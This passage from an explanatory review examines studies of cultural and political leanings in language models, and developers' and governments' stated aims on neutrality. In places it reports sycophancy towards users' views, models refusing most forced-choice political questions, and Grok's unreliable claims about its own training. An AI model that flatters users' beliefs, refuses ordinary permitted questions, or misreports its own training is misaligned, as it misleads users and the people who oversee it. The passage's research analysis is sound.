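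In the third study, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao, Viberg and colleagues placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the cultural map among 107 countries and territories. They told each model to answer as "an average human being" and, for all except GPT-3, averaged the results over ten wordings of that phrase. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models were on the self-expression side. The models differed more on the vertical axis, with no trend from older to newer ones.

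Tao's team mentions three possible causes: the English prompts, the training text and the values of developers in the United States. The design can't separate them, because every model came from OpenAI and every prompt was in English.

### Telling a model which country to answer for

A model that gives Western answers by default may have learned only those answers, or it may have learned others that it gives only when asked. Durmus and Tao both tested this by naming a country in the prompt.

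When Durmus and colleagues asked a model how someone from a given country would respond, its answers became most similar to those of people in that country, but some were stereotypes. One question was whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked to answer as a Russian. About 31% of Russians choose that answer, the same share as in the United States.

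Changing only the language did not have this effect. When the questions were in Russian, the model's answers were still more similar to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. Asked in Turkish, it answered that people should be free to call publicly for violent protests. Asked in English how someone from Turkey would respond, it answered that the government should be able to prevent such calls, as 57% of Turkish respondents had.

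Tao and colleagues recommend that users ask a model to answer as someone from a particular country, which they call "cultural prompting." This reduced GPT-4o's average distance from the 107 countries from 2.42 to 1.57, and brought the model closer to 71% of them. The distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) used software to search for better prompts for an open model. This also improved the average match, but some countries were still badly represented.

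The models thus contain some information about how people in other cultures answer, and the Western leaning is partly a default. That information may be limited, though. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' portrayals of different countries clustered near the middle of almost every scale, far from the answers people in those countries had given.

### Evidence from summaries and descriptions

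Three studies used tasks closer to ordinary requests than a survey is, at least in part.

In the oldest of these studies, *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, which predates ChatGPT, Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 to summarise texts with a clear moral or political message from several countries and languages. More than 93% of GPT-3's training text was in English. In almost every batch of three to five runs, at least one summary changed the message. For example, it turned a section of Australia's firearms law into a warning about lost liberties, and its summary of a speech by Angela Merkel in favour of admitting refugees called for limits on immigration. A few texts kept their message, including a speech by Tarana Burke, who founded the #MeToo movement.

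The researchers concluded that the changed messages tended to match dominant American values, a pattern that *Measuring the Machine* (2026) later described as the model's "normative centre of gravity". The evidence for "dominant" is thin. By the study's own figures, only minorities of Americans put gun rights ahead of gun control (47%) or believed that immigration increases unemployment (32%). The researchers also chose texts likely to conflict with American opinion and judged the changes themselves, and some changes look like plain misunderstandings. The study does show that a model can alter the values in a text it has only been asked to shorten. The summaries about guns and immigration also resembled American conservative views, whereas later surveys found chat models to be socially liberal. Evidence that a model's values are American is therefore not automatically evidence that they are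 liberal, or vice versa.

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, is a much larger study of how 19 models describe 3,991 political figures. The researchers tested each model in those of the six official United Nations languages that it supported. They first asked a model to tell them about someone, such as Edward Snowden. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They also tagged each figure with political positions, such as being for or against the European Union, and used these tags to calculate which positions a model favoured.

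The models differed mainly along a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Prompts in English, French and Spanish produced results towards the progressive end, and the Arabic-oriented models Jais and Silma were at the opposite extreme. The prompt language and the developer's region both affected the results, and the contrast was sharpest when both changed at once. American models prompted in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models prompted in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

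The method is less artificial than a questionnaire because nobody asked the models for their opinions. But each model graded its own text, so differences between models may partly reflect how they grade. The title also goes further than the data, because the researchers did not try to identify causes. A company's location affects its staff's beliefs, but also its choice of training text and, in China, the state rules on what its model may say. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was the most progressive and xAI's Grok the least. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic were more like Grok than like Gemini, which is hard to explain by their creators' ideology.

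Language also mattered in Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, which tested eight models in English and Mandarin. The researchers asked 39 questions about the current leader of each of 197 countries, such as whether the model approved of the leader's handling of the economy. They averaged the answers on a scale from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable). Subtracting the average for authoritarian leaders from the average for democratic ones gives the size of each model's preference for democratic leaders:

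| Model | Developer's country | Preference in English | Preference in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | US | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | US | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Grok 3 Beta | US | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 235B | China | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Ministral 8B | France | 0.19 | 0.04 |

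All eight models preferred democratic leaders in both languages, though the figures for Claude and Grok are less reliable because they often refused to answer. In English, the two Chinese models had a stronger preference than four of the five American ones. In Mandarin, every model was more favourable to authoritarian leaders than in English, and the preference for democratic leaders shrank in six of the eight.

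The researchers also gave the models the F-scale, a set of 30 statements from 1950 that measures authoritarian attitudes. In English, the models mostly rejected the statements. All eight models scored higher in Mandarin, although the difference was statistically significant for only four.

In the third test, the researchers asked each model to name a role model for each of 222 nationalities. On average, 38% of the people named in English were political figures, and 36% of those were authoritarian, including Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad. This is weaker evidence of a leaning, because the models seem to have used "role model" loosely, to mean someone historically important. When the researchers defined the term explicitly, the models still named some authoritarian figures, but fewer.

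### How far a model's position moves

The surveys and the other tasks agree on a rough direction for Western models in English. Whether anyone can say exactly where a model is on the cultural map is more doubtful. Nguyen and Ahmad repeated Tao's study with 12 models from the United States, Europe, China and Saudi Arabia. Two of them refused too many questions to get a position. The other ten were all on the self-expression side of the map when the prompt was neutral. These are the positions of six of them:

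| Model | Self-expression (x) | Secular values (y) | Distance from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 2.4 |
| Yi-6B (Chinese) | 3.28 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Chinese) | 3.38 | −0.60 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B (Chinese) | 1.81 | 3.96 | 4.2 |

Yi and the larger Qwen model are much closer to GPT-4o on the map than OpenAI's own GPT-4o-mini is. This need not conflict with Buyl's results, because the map's questions cover topics such as God, abortion and happiness. The models in Buyl's study differed most on Hong Kong and the Chinese leadership, which the map's questions don't cover.

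Nguyen and Ahmad then made the prompt friendlier or more combative without changing the questions. This moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units, which is more than GPT-4o's average distance of 1.57 from the countries it was imitating in Tao's study. Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.11. For each model and question, they also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

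All three terms are standard deviations. A ratio above 1 means that the noise was larger than the typical difference between models. This was true for 49 of the 117 testable pairs of model and question, and for GPT-4o on six of the ten questions.

A high ratio is a poor reason to doubt a Western leaning that nearly all the models share. The "signal" in the formula is how much the models differ from one another, not how much they differ from countries. If all 12 models rated homosexuality as highly justifiable, within a point of one another, the ratio could easily be above 1, although every model would be far from the average answer in Jordan. A high ratio is still a good reason to ignore rankings of models by culture.

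Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, challenge this research more broadly by testing three assumptions behind it: that a model's cultural leaning is stable, that its answers on a few issues predict its answers on the rest, and that a prompt can make it represent a given culture. They tested five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

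In one test of stability, researchers took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, with answers from 15 countries, and either reversed the order of the options or had the model reply with the option's text instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of a step on a four-point scale. A researcher could therefore make a model look more like one country or another just by changing the format. However, averaging over both orders, as Debevc and colleagues did with the Political Compass, would cancel much of the effect of option order. The finding most weakens studies that used a single format.

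Khan's team also looked for cultural preferences in a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated the results. The researchers then varied the rating scale, the role given to the model, whether it compared two letters or rated each separately, and whether it had to explain itself first. Some preferences were far more fragile than others. Requiring an explanation had an effect of 0.77 on the preference for long-term or short-term orientation, but only 0.015 on attitudes to hierarchy. Asking for reasons is a substantive change, since people also judge differently when they have to justify themselves.

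For the second assumption, the team used six cultural dimensions from the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's work, including individualism and attitudes to hierarchy. Each model answered on behalf of 13 countries. They grouped the 65 countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then tried to recover the same groups from fewer. With only one or two dimensions, the result was little better than chance, so a model that resembles a culture on one subject may not resemble it on another. Real survey answers from those countries gave the same result, so the difficulty of inferring a culture from a few questions is not specific to language models.

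The steering test gave the most negative result. The researchers prompted models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries and compared the 180 answers with those people actually gave. On average, the models were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another. When software optimised the prompts, the ratio was 1.94. People in another country would still have been a better guide to what Nigerians think than a model asked to answer as a Nigerian.

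Tao's more favourable result is compatible with this, because a model can reach roughly the right point on a two-dimensional map while getting many individual answers wrong. The ratios may also exaggerate the failure because, like Santurkar's measure, they give a worse score to a model that settles on a single option.

### The value of lives in different countries

Some researchers take the opposite view, that large models have coherent values which single questions fail to reveal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for these values by giving 23 models forced choices between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500 that included "You receive a pet parrot". They presented each pair in both orders to correct for any tendency to pick the first.

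If a model's preferences are coherent, a single scale of how much it values each outcome (its utility) should predict most of its choices. The researchers fitted such a scale to each model and found that it predicted larger models' choices better. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. The probability of such a cycle fell below 1% for the largest.

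The best-known result concerns human lives. The researchers compared different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

U is the utility of N lives, and a and b are numbers estimated from the choices. The curves show how many lives in one country have the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives appeared to have the same utility as one Japanese life. American lives had less utility than Chinese lives, and Chinese lives had less than Pakistani lives.

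The logarithm can make these exchange rates look dramatic. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a), so a difference in b of only 2.3 times a gives a rate of ten. When a model gives little weight to the number of lives, a is small, and a slight preference between countries becomes a large exchange rate.

Khan and colleagues retested this finding by asking GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of the 11 countries on two scales. The four-point scale forced it to favour one side, while the five-point scale had "no preference" in the middle. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, but it chose "no preference" for every pair on the five-point scale. The researchers conclude that the ranking is largely a product of the forced choice. They averaged ratings instead of fitting curves, so they did not repeat the original calculation.

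Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such preferences when asked directly, and they consider the pattern across many choices more revealing. They have a point, since a model with no tendency should not produce a consistent ranking once the effects of option order cancel out. Something about the country names therefore affects its choice. But this influence may be so weak that it disappears whenever the model can treat the lives as equal. Refusing to rank lives is also a kind of value, and many people would consider it the right one. Neither experiment shows what GPT-4o would do if it had to distribute emergency aid among countries.

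A neutral option does not remove every leaning. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues added a midpoint to the F-scale, the models' scores did not change significantly. A model can also share many values with Westerners without favouring Western people, since the model placed next to Finland on the cultural map gave American lives a low value in the ranking of lives.

### No agreed target

Few developers state which culture's values their models should have, so a cultural leaning is harder to call a failure by the developer's own standard than a partisan one. A consistent partisan leaning in ChatGPT, for example, would be a failure by OpenAI's standard.

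Anthropic came fairly close to stating a cultural aim for the model that Durmus and colleagues studied. Some of the principles used to train it encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, and others were based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The model still answered most like people in the United States and similar countries, which suggests that the principles had little effect. But a model can consider other perspectives without giving the answers most common in other countries, and Durmus's team explicitly makes no claim about the ideal level of cultural representation.

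Any precise target for a model's values would be controversial. A model could aim for the average person in the world, the average country, or the country of whoever is using it, and each would require different answers. A target based on human rights could conflict with all three. One question in GlobalOpinionQA is whether men make better business executives than women. In a country where most people agree that they do, a model that represented local opinion would go against the principle of equal treatment. In *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia therefore check models' answers against human rights principles as well as the values of WEIRD countries.

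In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026), Tijl De Bie, one of Buyl's co-authors, rejects neutrality as a target, saying it "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". This claim may be too strong for party politics, where a developer can check whether a model treats two parties alike. It is more persuasive for cultural values, because no midpoint between Finnish and Jordanian views on abortion or the importance of God would seem neutral to people in both countries.

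The German project OpenGPT-X designed Teuken, one of the 19 models in Buyl and colleagues' study, to reflect European values better than models trained mainly on English. When prompted in French and Spanish, Teuken was an outlier at the progressive end of the study's main scale. Its distinctive cultural leaning may be partly intentional.

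## What developers and governments said they intended

Teuken's designers stated which values they wanted their model to reflect, while most developers of commercial chat models have stated only which leanings they did not want. Outsiders can't watch the training, so these statements are the main evidence that the leanings in the studies above are unintended. But a company with customers of every political persuasion has good reason to deny taking sides, whether or not it does. Its statements deserve more trust when they admit something embarrassing to the company, or when somebody can compare them with what the company did.

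### OpenAI's statements

OpenAI published its first detailed statement in February 2023, a few weeks after the preprint that found ChatGPT left-libertarian. Users had been sharing answers they considered politically biased, and OpenAI conceded that many of their complaints were valid. It called any such biases "bugs, not features", because it had told its reviewers not to favour any political group.

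A software bug is a departure from what the programmers intended, so calling the biases bugs is a claim about OpenAI's aims and leaves open how large the biases were. OpenAI supported that claim with better evidence by publishing the part of its reviewer guidelines that dealt with political topics. But it also met with the reviewers every week to answer questions and clarify its guidance, which gave it regular chances to influence their ratings and notice any slant in them.

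The company's aim was also looser than strict neutrality. The Washington Post journalist Schaul (2026) recalls in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to make the default version of ChatGPT "as neutral as possible" but saw personalisation as the solution, because people disagree about what "neutral" means. In its February statement, OpenAI likewise promised users more control, but warned that too much could produce "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". It did not say where acceptable control ends and sycophancy begins, so it is hard to judge by the 2023 standard whether the small shift towards users' own party in the Princeton audit was a failure.

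In January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to office, OpenAI deleted a phrase about AI models being "politically unbiased by default" from a policy proposal. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025), a spokesperson said that OpenAI was streamlining the document and that its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, still stressed objectivity. The deletion is weak evidence that OpenAI's aim had changed, since nine months later it made the same commitment in stronger words.

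OpenAI's October 2025 post opened with the commitment that ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias "in any direction". By then the US government had ordered its agencies not to buy "woke" AI, and Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* noted that nobody was sure how a company could comply. A published test with improving scores would help a vendor in that position, but the order is unlikely to be the only reason for the test, because OpenAI had been working on it for months. Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, quotes a spokesperson repeating the commitment almost word for word in October 2026.

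### OpenAI's evaluation

OpenAI's October 2025 post describes a test covering about 100 topics from party platforms and cultural debates. OpenAI wrote five questions for each topic, about 500 in total: liberal and emotionally charged, mildly liberal, neutral, mildly conservative, and conservative and emotionally charged. On immigration, for example, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative question describes an invasion and asks why the military isn't dealing with it, while the charged liberal one asks about "racist border militarization".

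One of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers for the five faults that the company counts as political bias and gave each answer an overall score from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). OpenAI wrote reference answers that met its standard of objectivity and used them to check the grader.

On a scale of 0 to 1, the older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. If that percentage applies to those two figures, the improvement was 0.03 to 0.04 points. Even the reference answers scored above zero, so part of every score reflects how strict the grading was.

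The test is closer to ordinary use than a political quiz because the model writes a full answer instead of picking an option. Its main weakness for measuring political leanings is that the overall score doesn't show which way a model leans. A model that amplified angry liberals and angry conservatives equally could score the same as one that amplified only liberals. A 30% fall therefore shows that OpenAI's models committed fewer of the five faults, but it doesn't show that they moved towards the centre.

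OpenAI reported one finding about the direction of bias, which was that charged liberal prompts pulled its models away from objectivity more than charged conservative prompts did, across model families. This is probably the most informative result in the post, because it is awkward for a company that promises no bias in any direction. It is equally consistent with a model that leans left and with one that is more sycophantic towards liberals than towards conservatives.

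OpenAI controlled every part of the test, including the prompts, the reference answers and the grader, which was one of the models being tested. It intended to use the evaluation in training as well as testing, and a model trained for a test can improve more on that test than it does elsewhere. Brookings complains that OpenAI gave outsiders no way to reproduce the work. The evaluation left out web search, which many people use when they ask about current politics.

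### What a rate of 0.01% leaves out

OpenAI applied the same grading to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed any sign of political bias. This looks hard to reconcile with studies in which OpenAI's models take the left-wing side of most questions. The two results are compatible because the percentage is a share of everything ChatGPT writes, including recipes, computer code and holiday plans. If only political responses can show political bias, then

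biased share of all responses = political share of all responses × biased share of political responses

If the left-hand side is at most 0.01%, the upper limit on the last term varies widely with how common political conversations are. The shares in the first column below are invented.

| Political share of all responses | Highest possible share of political responses with signs of bias |
|---|---|
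| 5% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.02% | 50% |

OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. Without knowing how rare they are, readers can't tell which row of the table is closest to the truth.

A rare kind of conversation can still reach many people, since 0.01% of a billion responses is 100,000. Someone who asks ChatGPT one question about a Senate race and 500 about other things adds almost nothing to the political share of its traffic, but may still vote based on the answer. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites two surveys of how many US adults have used AI for election information, one finding 8% and the other 40%.

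The grader also judged one response at a time, so it could miss leanings that appear only across many. Suppose people ask a model for one good book about taxation, and it recommends a left-wing author eight times out of ten. Each recommendation could be reasonable, and a grader would have little reason to flag any of them.

### Meta, Google and Anthropic

Meta was more explicit than OpenAI about which way models lean. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), which Meta published when it released its Llama 4 models in April, called it "well-known" that all leading language models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics. Meta attributed this to "the types of training data available on the internet" and said its goal was to remove bias so that Llama could explain both sides of an issue.

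Meta also reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. On a set of such questions, fewer than 1% of its refusals treated the two sides unequally. Meta said Llama 4 gave answers with a "strong political lean" half as often as Llama 3.3, at a rate comparable to that of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

Meta's timing and its choice of Grok for comparison invite suspicion. Musk had marketed Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had apologised earlier that year for "too much censorship" on the company's platforms. Experts quoted in Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) thought that Meta was catering to the right's campaign against "woke" AI more than pursuing neutrality. Meta's admission that its own earlier models shared the fault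 is some evidence of sincerity, since a company trying only to look good would usually have little reason to admit a fault, but it is weaker evidence because the political climate rewarded the admission.

Meta's explanation, which blames the internet, is the less convincing part. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Its Latest AI Model Is Less Woke* points out that Meta had not disclosed what data it trained Llama 4 on, so nobody outside the company could check the claim. The explanation also leaves out fine-tuning, although Santurkar's study found that base models resembled moderates and OpenAI's fine-tuned models resembled liberals. Meta's new aim had no obvious effect on Llama's quiz results either. When Brookings tested the main chatbots later in 2025, it found no evidence that any except Grok had become meaningfully more conservative.

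Google and Anthropic described similar aims when responding to a Washington Post test of their models. In June 2026 a Google spokesperson told Schaul that the company designs Gemini to give balanced answers "that don't favor any political ideology". An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally and tests for bias before every launch. OpenAI, also responding to the test, described ChatGPT as objective by default. Google and OpenAI added that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers the Post reported. These statements are weak evidence about intentions, because almost any company would reply to a critical article in the same way.

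### Grok and Arya

Some developers have announced which way they want a model to lean, so others can check how reliably such intentions take effect. In July 2025 a user of X asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. According to Brookings, he released a new version the next day, which answered "sub-replacement fertility rates". The New York Times compared the versions released in May and July and found that the answers to more than half of its political questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy.

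In this case Grok's developer said what he disliked, and the answer changed within a day. Brookings thinks fine-tuning was the most likely cause of the shift, but a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before each conversation, would fit a one-day turnaround at least as well.

Changing Grok's politics as a whole has proved harder than changing one answer. Brookings found that Grok had moved right on the Political Compass but still counted as an "establishment liberal" on a Pew quiz. In the Washington Post's June 2026 test, it gave more right-leaning answers than any other model. Even so, 40% of its answers contained only left-leaning arguments and 33% only right-leaning ones, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. On trans rights it took only the right-leaning side, which is also Musk's public position.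 The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* takes this as a sign that somebody intervened on that topic. That is plausible, but a match between a model and its owner on one issue can't prove it.

Grok looked much more partisan in October 2026, in Convovo's forced-choice test on the midterm elections. When Grok 4.7 named a candidate from one of the two main parties, it chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038 answers, or 92%. Grok could search the web in that test, so its choices may partly reflect the sources it found, and they do not show that xAI trained it to support Republicans. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) also describes a follow-up in which Convovo turned off search. Some prompts kept the original question, while others also listed the candidates' names and parties. With the lists, Grok refused on all three attempts in 441 of 479 races. Those prompts both removed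 search and added the lists, so that figure alone can't show which change caused the refusals.

xAI's critics have cited Grok itself as a witness. In letters to AI companies, the Office of Senator Markey, a Democrat, quoted Grok's statement of May 2025 that "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right". The quotation is poor evidence, whatever the truth about xAI. A model has no reliable memory of its own training and can easily produce such a sentence from news coverage of its developer.

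The social media company Gab had a more explicit aim for its model Arya, which it describes as "built with Christian values and conservative principles". Gab seems to have succeeded on quizzes. Arya was the most conservative of the seven chatbots Brookings tested, and when asked to rate the two main American parties out of 100, it gave Republicans 70 and Democrats 20. But when Brookings asked each question three times, Arya's answers differed on 42.5% of the questions, and it sometimes scrambled the words of the option it was choosing.

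But when Arya wrote short answers for the Post, it gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one. Nearly half of its answers presented both sides. Gab may have trained it to pick conservative options without changing how it argues in its own words. The Post supplied its own system prompt, which may have replaced instructions from Gab that normally make Arya more conservative. Gab may also have changed the model in the many months between the two tests.

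The difficulties xAI and Gab had make the other developers' denials more believable. If a company that openly wants a conservative model gets one that often argues for the left, a company can also sincerely want a neutral model and fail to get one. The denials are less believable for single answers, because a developer can often quickly change an answer it knows about and dislikes, as Grok's overnight change suggests.

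### China's content rules

In China, the government sets some of the aims. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that incites subversion of state power, promotes separatism or harms the country's image. They must also prevent discrimination, for example by ethnicity or sex, when they select training data and design algorithms. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment.

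When a Chinese model repeats the government's position on Tibet, the repetition is therefore probably intended. The rules may explain why DeepSeek matched the government's position on all five of Alali's questions about China. The developer still decides how to comply, whether by filtering the training text, fine-tuning the model or blocking certain answers.

The rules explain much less about other subjects. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers to the Post's questions about American politics. One of those arguments was against the death penalty, which China still uses. So a model can have the leaning its government demands on some questions while also having one that apparently nobody demanded.

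### The American order against "woke AI"

The United States has tried to discourage ideological leanings through federal purchasing. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14319*, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", signed in July 2025, allows agencies to buy only language models that satisfy two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order does not regulate sales to other customers.

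The order is less neutral than its second principle. It describes DEI as a threat to reliable AI and gives three examples, all conservative complaints, including a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump attacked "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models at the signing. His stated aims therefore combine an objection to ideological models in general with an objection to one ideology.

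Under the order, developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, so a company whose model leans left by accident does not breach this rule. Even a deliberate judgment is allowed if the user asks for it or can readily find out about it, and vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. The rest of the neutrality principle is broader because it covers how models must behave, though the word "manipulate" also suggests a purpose. On a natural reading, the order is strictest about intentional leanings, which most developers deny having, and it gives them another reason to deny them.

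The White House budget office turned the order into instructions for agencies in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". It requires agencies to request four things from every vendor:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary document about the model, its data or the wider system
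- guidance for users
- a way to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency that wants more can ask for system prompts, bias test results, and details of any changes made to comply with another government's rules, such as China's content rules or European law.

The guidance contains no test of neutrality and no maximum score. Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the guidance does not prohibit agencies from buying any particular model. But a vendor can lose its contract if it refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until March 2026 to change their purchasing policies. The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them. It will expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

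Agencies have since taken somewhat different approaches. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, put the "unbiased AI principles" into a draft contract clause. Technology companies including Microsoft and Nvidia objected, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The final clause took effect in October 2026. GSA had removed the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and most mentions of the principles, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models respond factually.

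GSA kept the right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend their use at any time. Contractors must report any change that materially increases bias within seven days. These provisions don't mention intent, so a model that leans by accident could fail. The clause may change again because formal rulemaking is due to follow, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

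The Pentagon stayed closer to the original order. In a memo of 20 October 2026, it reminded its purchasing officials that compliance is mandatory and gave them standard contract language for enforcing both principles, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The order was still in force in early December 2026, but its requirements for vendors varied partly by agency.

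### From "we did not aim for it" to "nobody chose it"

If OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic are all sincere, none of them set out to make a left-leaning model. That does not mean nobody chose the leaning, because developers make many deliberate decisions that can tilt a model even when tilting it is not their purpose.

Developers decide which parts of the internet to train on and how much weight to give them, though Meta's explanation makes the internet's influence sound beyond their control. Brookings names Reddit, whose users lean left, and Wikipedia as major sources. A developer might choose both because they are large and easy to obtain, without considering politics, and still be able to reduce their share later. Developers also decide whom to hire as raters and what instructions to give them.

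Rules against harmful content are another deliberate choice. If a developer forbids its model to demean any group, and one party's usual arguments come closer to breaking that rule than the other's, the model will refuse that party's side more often, although nobody wrote a partisan rule. Meta measured unequal refusals separately, which suggests that it considered this a real problem.

The pictures mentioned in the order are probably the historically inaccurate images of America's Founding Fathers and of Nazis that Google's Gemini generated in 2024. Brookings suggests that Google may have overcorrected for racial bias during training. Google chose the correction, but surely nobody there wanted it to produce images of racially diverse Nazis. The Trump administration describes what is apparently the same episode as a model "trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy", which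 treats the result as part of the choice. People can agree on the facts of such a case and still disagree about what the company chose, because they disagree about how far responsibility for a rule extends to its side effects. A company's sincere account of its aims can't settle that disagreement.

In early 2023 OpenAI could reasonably say that it had not expected ChatGPT's leaning. By April 2025 Meta was calling the leaning of all leading models well known, and six months later OpenAI published its own finding about charged liberal prompts. A developer that releases a model with the same leaning after that can hardly claim to be surprised by it, even if it can still deny having wanted it.

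A developer may release a model with a known leaning without approving of it. It may not know how to remove the leaning, and the experience of xAI and Gab suggests that this is difficult. It may also think that removing the leaning would make the model worse. The Decoder points out that right-leaning positions on some topics conflict with the scientific consensus, so a model that always gave them equal room would be less accurate. Or the developer may have cared more about other things. Only in the first case is it close to true that nobody chose the leaning.

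Google's result makes the first explanation harder to accept for ordinary written answers. In the Post's test, Gemini presented both sides more than 90% of the time, so at least one developer had found a way to do it. But Gemini models have been among the furthest left on the Political Compass when researchers made them pick an option, so Google may have changed how Gemini discusses politics without changing which side it takes when it has to choose.

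## Experiments that change the prompt or the person asking

Gemini's mix of balanced written answers and left-wing quiz answers suggests that a model's measured politics depends on the task. Researchers have tested this by asking the same political questions while changing details such as the wording of the instructions, the order of the options, the language or the asker's stated identity. In most experiments, the size of the leaning changed a good deal, but its direction usually stayed the same. The main exception is that models often give conservative answers to people who say they are conservative.

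### Forced choices, paraphrases and free text

In January 2024 Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues tested ten models for *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They first reviewed the 12 earlier studies that had given a language model the Political Compass. Ten of these used forced choice, and only three did anything more than repeat the same prompt to check whether their results were robust.

The researchers then showed each model the 62 statements and the four options without telling it to choose one. The quiz has no neutral option, so only an answer that picked a side counted as valid. Three versions of GPT and a model called Zephyr gave no valid answers. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral, gave valid answers for 76% of the statements. Of 100 sampled invalid answers, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, 63 argued both sides, 22 argued one side and only six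 were refusals.

The researchers argue that if a model takes a side only under pressure, that side is a poor basis for conclusions about the model. This is a fair point about everyday use, where few people apply such pressure. But a forced choice can still reveal a tendency, because a model with none would pick each side about equally often. The wording of the instruction also mattered for the Llama 2 models, which stopped giving valid answers when the researchers added "or I will lose my job." GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers with any wording they tried.

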